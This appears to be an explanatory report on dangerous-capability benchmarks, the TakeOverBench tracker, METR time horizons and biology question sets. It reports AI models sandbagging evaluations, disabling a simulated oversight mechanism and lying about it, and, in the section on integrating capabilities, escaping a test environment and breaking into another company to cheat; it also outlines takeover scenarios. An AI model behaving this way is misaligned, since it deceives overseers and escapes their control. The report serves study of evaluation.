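# Benchmarks for AI takeover-relevant capabilities, and the problem of out-of-date results

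## What the tests measure, and how a result goes out of date

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will. This has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a wider family of "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some researchers whose work it reviews think human extinction is a plausible result. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

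Part of this disagreement is about present facts, which people can check by testing models. For example, before OpenAI and Anthropic widely released GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center tested whether the two language models could spread on their own. Developers, government institutes and independent groups now run many such tests, mostly on frontier models (the most capable at a given date).

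An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on elicitation, the effort testers make to get its best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Elicitation includes building a harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act in steps, and setting a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write on one task. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

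### The nine capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They considered misuse by people as well as AI systems acting on their own, but each capability has a fairly direct use in a takeover.

| Capability | What it covers | What it would contribute to a takeover |
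|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding flaws in computer systems, exploiting them and avoiding detection | Access to machines, data and money that people meant to keep closed |
| Deception | Making believable false statements, withholding the right facts, passing as a human | Time, because overseers do not notice what is happening |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping beliefs and getting people to do things they otherwise would not | Human helpers, for physical work or for official permission |
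| Political strategy | Planning for influence among many actors in a complex social setting | Lasting power over institutions |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones | Force against people who resist |
| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles | A way to join the other abilities into one campaign |
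| AI development | Building new AI systems or improving existing ones | Stronger successors and more of them |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart, and knowing facts about itself | Good behaviour under observation and different behaviour elsewhere |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money, buying computing power and running further AI systems | Survival when people shut down any single copy |

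Shevlane and colleagues left generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet, off their list, although a takeover would presumably need those too. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities. They omit weapons acquisition and political strategy but add theory of mind (the ability to infer what other people believe and want) and oversight evasion (getting around monitoring or disabling it). They note that experts have not agreed on which combination of abilities, or what level of each, would be enough. So there is no official set of tests, and anyone who tracks these capabilities has to choose their own.

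### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Everything on the list is an ability. Researchers need different tests for a model's propensity, which is how inclined it is to use an ability harmfully. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model can have one without the other. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without any misalignment (a tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users), while one that constantly disobeys its instructions may lack the skill to do any damage.

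Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires both, and that people must also deploy the system somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A model with access to cloud computing and permission to open accounts or move money has more opportunity than one that only answers questions in a chat window.

Many tests look only at capability, and a proposal by Shevlane and colleagues helps explain why. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Under that rule, a tester can assume the worst case and set propensity aside. Propensity is also harder to test directly, since good behaviour in the settings testers thought of gives little assurance about behaviour in others. Researchers do sometimes build honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could do harm apparently unobserved. A model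 that does harm in a honeypot reveals something about its propensity, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test.

In practice, the two kinds of test overlap. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This is good evidence that they can do these things, but much weaker evidence about what they would do without such an instruction.

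### What follows from a failure, and from a pass

When a model does badly on a hacking test, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. The testers tried certain prompts, certain tools and a certain number of attempts, but the model's real ability is the best result anyone could get from it by any method. The test doesn't measure how much more the model can do.

A better harness can raise a model's score substantially without any change to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a type of memory error. In a better harness built by Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating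 the original 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of fourteen or more.

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that no amount of extra testing of the current kind can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. They make a partial exception for misuse, where testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, and may have advantages such as versions of the model without safety training. An AI system acting on its own is a harder case because it might use abilities that no human tester found. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was more hopeful. Its call for proposals in early 2025 asked for work towards reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets". The budget limit matters because one can test a claim that nobody spending a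 given sum on elicitation can get a model to do something. But the claim expires when better tools arrive or the same sum buys more computing.

Passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities only if the model solved the task. It could also pass because it had seen the answer in training or found a loophole in the scoring. Barnett and Thiergart omit this condition when they hold that success on a task conclusively establishes the capability.

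Even a clear pass on one test does not show that a takeover is possible. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues add that a system would have to use them in sequence, over a long period and in the real world. Skill at one step may also make little difference if another step is the bottleneck. Musheno gives an example from biology. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial of hands-on laboratory work, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multistage task.

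It is unclear how far current systems are from joining the steps, and assessments of this go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not integrate capabilities in the way required. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to its preliminary account, summarised by CSIS, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability, gained wider privileges, moved from system to system and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This is still nowhere near control over humanity's future, but the models carried out a chain of several steps against real targets, which the February assessment would have led few readers to expect.

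### Five ways a result goes out of date or misleads

In the simplest case, a result is out of date because nobody has run a current model on the benchmark. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o to illustrate progress towards autonomous replication. In April, TakeOverBench, a public tracker, listed a Claude 3.7 Sonnet score that had not been updated for thirteen months. Such scores may be accurate for the old models, but they show only that the frontier was at least that capable when those models were tested.

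A test may also have saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when its top models score close to the highest performance observed and statistical noise could account for the differences among them. It reports near-identical scores for the top systems on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. By its index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated.

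A saturated benchmark may still be a valid test of a task that models have mastered. But it cannot measure further progress, so two models with the same score may differ greatly on harder tasks.

Leaked or faulty tasks can also distort results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering, OpenAI found tests that rejected correct solutions, and scores that increasingly reflected what models had seen in training. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, raises scores, while a broken test lowers them and can produce a plateau that looks like a limit of ability. Keeping the test questions private is the obvious defence against contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This evidence is thin because their sample had only four private benchmarks, and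 it bears more on saturation in general than on contamination.

A result can also mislead because the testers used weak tools or little computing power by today's standard. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in intermediate steps significantly improved its performance. Differences in computing power also make models harder to compare. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, first came out, the best models solved less than 2% of it. OpenAI later reported 25% for its model o3, but Open Philanthropy noted that o3 also used much more computing power on its answers. Both the model and the extra computing power contributed to the rise, but the two scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

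Finally, a model can behave differently when it is being tested, which is the most awkward case for testers. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Researchers call this sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues also quote reasoning that o3 produced during an evaluation, in which it considered deliberately performing worse to avoid detection. Further training on the task can reveal some hidden abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart observe that this requires examples of success, which nobody has for abilities beyond those of humans. A model can also inflate its score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

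Old models, weak tools and sandbagging make current AI look less capable than it is, and saturation hides any later progress. Leaks and loopholes make AI look more capable than it is, but the two kinds of error do not cancel out. In a test of dangerous abilities, understatement is the more serious error because it may lead people to relax their precautions.

### How much weight the tests can bear

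Nobody in this literature proposes to stop testing. The dispute is about which decisions should rest on the results.

One argument for relying on capability tests is that nothing better is available. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation one of the main tools for assessing AI risk and want developers to use it throughout a model's life. They would test smaller models before a large training run, test again at intervals during the run, and delay or pause it if the results are worrying enough. Another argument is political. Experts who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on an "if-then commitment", a developer's promise to take a stated step, such as pausing training, if a model crosses a stated threshold of ability. Keeping that promise requires measuring whether the model has crossed the threshold.

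Open Philanthropy backed such commitments but worried that evaluation was not mature enough to support them. It found existing benchmarks too easy or too narrow. Many could at best help rule out a serious risk, and it wanted tests on which a strong performance would be compelling evidence that the risk is real. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in the world.

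Barnett and Thiergart argue that early warning depends on milder "precursor" abilities appearing long enough before the dangerous ones for someone to run a test. That interval may be shorter than the time between tests. Both kinds of ability may also arrive together, or a breakthrough may skip the expected order. If a powerful model is misaligned, a test after training may come too late, because training it and using it inside the company are already risky. They still grant that evaluations can mark the latest point at which people must act.

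Shevlane and colleagues concede much of this. They call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they list unnoticed capabilities, deceptive behaviour under test and too much trust in results among the limitations of their proposal. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a reassuring result means. Both sides have a reason to act if a model plainly performs a dangerous task, but a failure justifies proceeding only if the elicitation was strong, the tasks were sound and the model did not hold back. Sceptics doubt that anyone can show all of this for the systems that matter most.

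Both sides also have reason to want more frequent tests. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report conceded in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that a yearly report could not keep up, and they began publishing updates in between. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend long-term funding for evaluators outside the AI companies, who would keep writing new tests, keep some questions private under strict access controls, and track performance on real tasks over time.

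## Public trackers and the age of the scores they show

A tracker is a public page or regular report that collects capability scores over time. TakeOverBench tracks only abilities that could contribute to an AI takeover. It was launched on January 22, 2026 by two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. PauseAI wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and the Observatory tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Both have an interest in making AI look dangerous, but the tracker's main weakness is that it understates what current AI can do, because most of its scores are for models that their developers have since replaced.

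The makers copy scores from public leaderboards and system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models) rather than running their own tests. The project is open source, and the makers invite outsiders to comment and contribute.

### From benchmarks to takeover scenarios

The tracker's makers began with the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, looked at dozens of public benchmarks, and picked the ones they thought most rigorous and relevant. The tracker has nine rows but covers eight of the nine capabilities, because it splits weapons acquisition into a chemical and a biological row and has no row for deception.

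TakeOverBench chose its benchmarks partly by whether other people were still using them. For cyber-offense it chose Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, partly because the Cybench leaderboard was active. Its *Cyber-offense* page calls Meta's CyberSecEval an equally valid alternative "should recent results become available". For self-proliferation it chose RepliBench, which has 86 tasks, over two rival suites with only a few tasks each. For biology it chose the Virology Capabilities Test. Its *Biological weapons development* page explains that it did so because the major AI companies share the test through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

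Some of the benchmarks are distant proxies, as TakeOverBench's makers acknowledge. The political strategy row uses ForecastBench, which tests predictions of real events and, according to TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page, does not directly measure political strategy. The persuasion row uses MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to steer another into saying a codeword. People may be harder or easier to persuade than models. The makers would like regular experiments on people, but found that such studies often tested too few models to compare.

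TakeOverBench links the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. A takeover using weapons of mass destruction requires seven of them, including hacking, self-proliferation, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. A takeover through persuasion and manipulation requires six. A takeover through collusion between AI systems in powerful positions requires three (long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy). A takeover through self-improvement requires only AI development.

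TakeOverBench does not predict that any of its scenarios will happen. Its page *AI takes over by self-improving* presents its story as one of many possible ones, and claims only that such scenarios "become possible" once AI systems have the listed capabilities. The page's sources range from I. J. Good's 1966 speculations about an ultraintelligent machine to recent experiments in automated research. The page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* makes the same claim, and its sources include Anthropic's report of a cyber-espionage campaign that AI orchestrated.

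This claim is hard to test because it treats a capability as something a system either has or lacks, while the benchmarks give percentages. In the launch post, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) concedes that nobody knows which levels are dangerous, and that it is not always clear how to measure them. Each row also shows the best score by any model. In April 2026 the leading persuasion score came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the leading self-proliferation score from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart does not show that any one system has all the abilities a scenario requires.

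The tracker also projects future scores. For benchmarks with a maximum score, it fits a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near the top. For measures without a maximum, it fits exponential growth. It uses only scores that set a new record, and each projection starts from the latest record-holder.

Several rows have too few records for a logistic projection to work well. The RepliBench row lists seven models, but only five set a record on release. MakeMeSay has only two records. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* page shows 50% for GPT-4o Mini in August 2024 and 60% for DeepSeek V3 that December, which Gemini 2.0 Flash equalled in February 2025. Even with its ceiling fixed at 100%, a logistic curve has two free parameters, its steepness and the date it passes 50%. Two rising scores determine both, so the curve would fit them perfectly even if its forecast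 were wrong. The projection would also start from a score more than a year old, so its first part would cover months that had already passed.

### Nine rows and their ages

The table gives the rows of TakeOverBench as they stood on April 3, 2026. The ages come from its own label, "months no update".

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
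| Biological weapons development | Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Cyber-offence | Cybench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview with PiEvolve, an agent by Fractal AI Research | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5, shown the crowd's forecast | 7 |
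| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Deception | None | – | – | – |

The scores have a median age of six months, and no model released in 2026 has the top score in any row. Scores in any row unchanged since April are even older.

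The age on the label appears to be measured from the leading model's release rather than the test date. TakeOverBench's *Self-proliferation* page lists February 24, 2025 as the date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives 13 full months by April 3. The planning row is better evidence because the two ways of counting give different answers there. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, little more than three months before the April copy. Anthropic released the model on November 24, which gives the four months on the label.

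Measuring a row's age from the model's release date is defensible, since readers mostly want to know how old the model is. But it doesn't show why the row is old, and the reasons vary widely.

The tracker's RepliBench results were out of date because nobody had run the benchmark on newer models, so the tracker's makers could not have fixed them by updating their website. Otto complained about this lack of testing at the tracker's launch, when the results were already nearly a year behind, and asked for more work on running existing benchmarks.

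The tracker's makers probably could have updated the ForecastBench row. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the benchmark's operators at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that a new round of forecasts starts every two weeks and that the leaderboard changes nightly as questions resolve. Yet the tracker's long list of ForecastBench results includes no model released after August 2025, even among the entries that scored close to zero. The makers most likely copied the leaderboard in the second half of 2025 and did not return to it.

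The MakeMeSay row did not reflect frontier capabilities even when it was new. Its seven models include several small ones but no Claude model and none of OpenAI's reasoning models, although OpenAI had adapted the test for its o1 family. The score is therefore less informative than its age of 13 months suggests.

Scores can also rise by very different amounts over the same number of months. On Cybench, the best score rose from 38% to 55% in the eight weeks between the releases of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The record on the Virology Capabilities Test rose only from 44% to 48% between April and November 2025. It later rose further, and by August 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had reported that an unreleased model beat every other model SecureBio had tried on that test.

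Rerunning a test does not help much once it is too easy for current models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that companies were already redesigning hacking benchmarks by July. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new one in late June that measures whether models can run code on a remote machine, gain wider privileges and reach a restricted network. Axios also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". A tracker that switches to a harder benchmark shows more informative scores, but they can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the old one.

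### Eight hours or forty

The planning row shows how much a score can depend on the scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. To put this on the same chart as test scores, TakeOverBench had to choose how many hours would count as 100%.

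The team first set the threshold at eight hours, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 60% (289 minutes divided by 480). Within hours of the launch, Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments on Otto's post that METR did not consider eight hours of autonomy enough for a takeover and that its "working lower bound" was 40 hours. The team member who had collected most of the data, posting as HugoSave, agreed that eight hours was somewhat arbitrary and had not known of METR's figure. A new scale based on 40 hours went live on January 29, lowering the model's score to 12% (289 divided by 2,400).

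The model's score had fallen by four-fifths, although the model had not changed. A reader who saw the chart before and after could easily have thought that a danger had decreased. The change also moved the projected date back, because if time horizons grow exponentially, a target five times as long takes about 2.3 more doublings to reach (2^2.3 ≈ 5).

METR does not hold the 40-hour figure very firmly. When another commenter asked whether it was an official view, Kwa pointed to METR's report on GPT-5 and wrote that "working lower bound" was perhaps too strong. He said the figure was more like an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication, in which AI systems spread and sustain themselves outside human control, and for a tenfold "uplift", which in METR's work refers to the acceleration of AI research. He also doubted whether anyone could measure time horizons that long.

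Kwa did not know the exact reasoning behind the 40-hour figure, but he supported it by arguing that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. An AI system with a 40-hour horizon that did the equivalent while continuously evading detection would need other advantages to make up for its limited planning. It would also need to have overcome present weaknesses, such as poor performance against adversaries and in settings with many agents. This suggests that 40 hours may be too low for a takeover, so the argument supports the figure as a warning level but not as the point where danger begins.

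METR also considers factors other than the time horizon when it judges risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it saw no risky changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access.

The 40-hour scale also extends beyond what METR could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. Sixteen hours is 40% of the scale, so any higher percentage in the planning row would have been unreliable. Lower scores can also be very uncertain, which a single percentage doesn't show. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes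 to 20 hours 25 minutes, or from about 5% to 51% on this scale.

By April the row was also behind METR's own published results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20 and corrected a calculation error on March 3. With METR's figure of about 12 hours for that model, TakeOverBench would have shown 30% instead of 12%, or 150% on the original scale.

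### The critics and the makers' replies

Jamie Harris could not tell what the percentages on the main chart measured, and asked whether a line projected to reach 100% in a year meant a takeover in a year. Otto replied that it did not. He wrote that the score is usually the share of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly, with one or two exceptions, and that nobody knows what level of capability would allow a takeover. The individual benchmark plots mark human expert performance where that is meaningful, but the makers left these marks off the home page to keep it tidy.

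He also cited a survey as evidence that people understood the site. Fifteen people with a technical background had described in their own words what it tracked, and almost all were right. But this doesn't address Harris's point, because someone can know that the site tracks dangerous AI capabilities and still misread a line that climbs towards 100%.

The exceptions matter more than the reply suggests. In the planning row, 100% is a target that the makers chose. In the ForecastBench row, 100% is the accuracy of the best forecaster in the dataset and 0% is the accuracy of the worst. Accuracy is measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened. Lower Brier scores are better, so the makers invert the scale for display. A model's percentage on this row could fall just because a better forecaster joined the dataset. The scores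 of 12% for planning and 23% for political strategy can't be meaningfully compared, so they don't show that AI is further along in either.

Another weakness of the ForecastBench score is that GPT-5 earned its 23% with the crowd's forecast in its prompt, which the home page does not explain. The highest score in the row for a model without that forecast was 12%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that several models copy the crowd's forecast when they see it. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people and so has a stake in the comparison, but the benchmark's own team has acknowledged the copying. Copying a good forecast shows very little skill at planning, and even less at politics.

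Another reader, Trym Braathen, asked why Claude models held most of the top places when he thought Gemini was the strongest at the time. HugoSave answered that Anthropic published more data. The newest Cybench scores came from system cards for Claude and for xAI's Grok, and the card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a virology score, while there was none for Gemini 3 Pro. In the April copy, Claude models led six of the nine rows. That count reflects both which companies publish results and which have the best models, and readers cannot tell from the chart how much each contributes.

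A tracker could also encourage companies to train their models to do well on the benchmarks it lists. Otto Barten, who wrote the launch post, responded to this concern on another forum. He argued that many of the listed abilities, such as those relevant to bioweapons, have little commercial value, so companies have little reason to train for them. Where an ability does have commercial value, as with METR's tasks, he said companies mostly train for the benchmark already. He added that TakeOverBench only collects existing scores, so companies could do this without it. He thought the benefit of better information for researchers, policymakers and the public outweighed the remaining risk, though he said this was not obvious.

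*How to game the METR plot* gives some support to Barten's point about METR. It notes that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its measured horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Barten's argument is weaker for hacking, which he does not discuss and which overlaps with ordinary software work. But a small campaign site probably adds little to the pressure companies already put on themselves by advertising benchmark scores at every release.

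### Other trackers and their sources

METR publishes only results from its own tests. These cover long-horizon tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but not persuasion or weapons. METR keeps a dated log of additions, so readers can calculate the delay between a model's release and its score. METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release, Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 39.

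Some models wait longer or never get a score. In May 2026 METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair and several people check suspicious runs for cheating. ForecastBench can update every night because a program collects the forecasts, which are scored against the outcomes of real events. Much of the difference in how current the two are comes from the kind of test, so a tracker that lists both will show scores of very different ages even if its owners are diligent.

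Like METR, three other organisations test models from many developers and publish the results together, but they cover more kinds of risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, with results on biology and chemistry, hacking and self-replication. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, launched a risk monitoring platform in November 2025 that covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a dashboard that compares models on capability and safety benchmarks.

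Epoch AI, a research institute, runs some of the tests on its benchmark hub and takes other results from outside. Its entry for long tasks is METR's time horizon, and both the scores and the explanation of the test are out of date. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task, mostly in one standard harness. METR now describes six runs per task and a choice among several harnesses for each model, so Epoch's description doesn't match how METR produced its recent results.

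Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* draws less directly on the tests. It presents the state of AI to a general audience, using Epoch's capability and computing data, METR's time horizons and several incident databases. It also uses an index of automated research that Anthropic published in September 2026, so its last update is more recent than the April copy of TakeOverBench.

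These pages share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. TakeOverBench, Epoch and Globaia all take their time horizons from METR, so the same figure on all three is a single measurement. When METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, any page that had already copied an affected figure stayed wrong until somebody changed it.

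## Question sets with an answer key: biology, chemistry and forecasting

Many scores on public trackers come from question sets. A model answers a list of questions, and the testers compare its answers with a key. ForecastBench is unusual because its questions are about future events, so nobody has the key until the events happen.

### How experts write and score the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the organisation recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio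 removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web and left out some material it considered too hazardous. The final set has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

Testers usually score the VCT on an all-or-nothing basis. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selects, its accuracy over N questions is

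Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two sets match and 0 if they don't. Four statements allow 16 different selections and ten allow 1,024, so blind guessing earns about 6% at best. On an ordinary question with four choices it earns 25%.

Small scoring decisions can change the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, mentions that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, so the scoring program treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring.

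Refusals cause more trouble, because a model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that doesn't know. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related set about viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. Testers can leave refused questions out of the score, but then they compare models on different questions.

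Human experts' scores also depend on the rules. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a procedure for tests in this format in which experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer a question they had not seen before, using any resource except language models and colleagues. On the VCT, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from their declared areas of expertise, and they still averaged 22.1%.

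The experts' scores on the VCT are surprisingly low for a test that virologists wrote. SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key represents the consensus of several virologists, which individuals often miss but leading models are good at finding. A model that beats the experts on the VCT has therefore beaten individuals, but it may not beat a research group, since people in a real laboratory normally ask their colleagues about difficult problems.

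### The scores and their dates

On the original VCT, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. SecureBio also tested older models and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median expert. That model was released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio had a test that could measure this.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all.

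SecureBio released a second version of the VCT in July 2026, with 279 questions. Reflection ran the 107 questions that have no images on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. GPT-5.5 was tested on a different version that included images, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5.

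| Test | Questions | Expert score | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, first version | 322, select all correct statements | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 52.0% (GPT-5.5 before release, April 2026) |
| VCT, second version, text only | 107, select all correct statements | 21.1% | – | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, published November 2026) |
| WMDP | 4,157, choose one of four | – | 76.3% on biology (Yi-34B, 2024) | 78.2% on chemistry (GLM-5.3, published November 2026) |
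| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice, 82 in the ProtocolQA part | – | – | Above human level on some parts (2025) |
| ChemBench | Chemistry questions | – | – | 66% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released February 2025) |

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 each. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues also wanted to help researchers develop "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Their unlearning method cut the biology score of the model Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above guessing.

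WMDP shows that a recent test date does not guarantee an up-to-date result. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, counted the benchmark as largely saturated in June 2025. Yet when Reflection ran WMDP's 408 chemistry questions on much newer models, they scored only 58.6% to 78.2%.

The procedure probably explains much of this. Reflection measured which of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability of coming next and counted that as its answer, without letting the model write anything first. Current models often do better when they can reason before answering, so these scores may well understate their knowledge.

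LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, covers everyday research work such as finding facts in papers, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. In its ProtocolQA part, the writers put errors into published laboratory protocols and ask how to correct them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a version of ProtocolQA with 82 questions.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had nearly saturated several parts of the original LAB-Bench or passed human level on them. The new benchmark has about 1,900 tasks, and models must write most answers instead of choosing from a list. In some tasks they must also find a figure within a full paper, or find the paper itself, whereas the original showed them the figure. On comparable groups of tasks, the models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original, so much of their earlier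 success depended on the simpler format.

ChemBench is the weakest of the four as a measure of danger. It tests general chemistry, but TakeOverBench uses it to represent chemical weapons development, defined as including synthesis, assembly and deployment. WMDP's chemistry questions match that definition better, and Reflection's results cover much newer models than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Switching to WMDP would give TakeOverBench more recent chemistry results, but only for open-weight models, and the scores are probably too low.

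### Cheap to repeat and quick to saturate

A question set needs no laboratory or volunteers, and usually no tools. For its VCT run, Reflection had each model answer 107 questions three times, and a program marked the 321 short answers. In Reflection's biology tasks where models work with software, a single attempt could take two and a half hours. Question sets are easy enough to run that *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* could test 27 models on eight of them.

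AI companies rely heavily on question sets that can be graded automatically. Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies and found that these sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They call these benchmarks the only kind of evaluation whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies.

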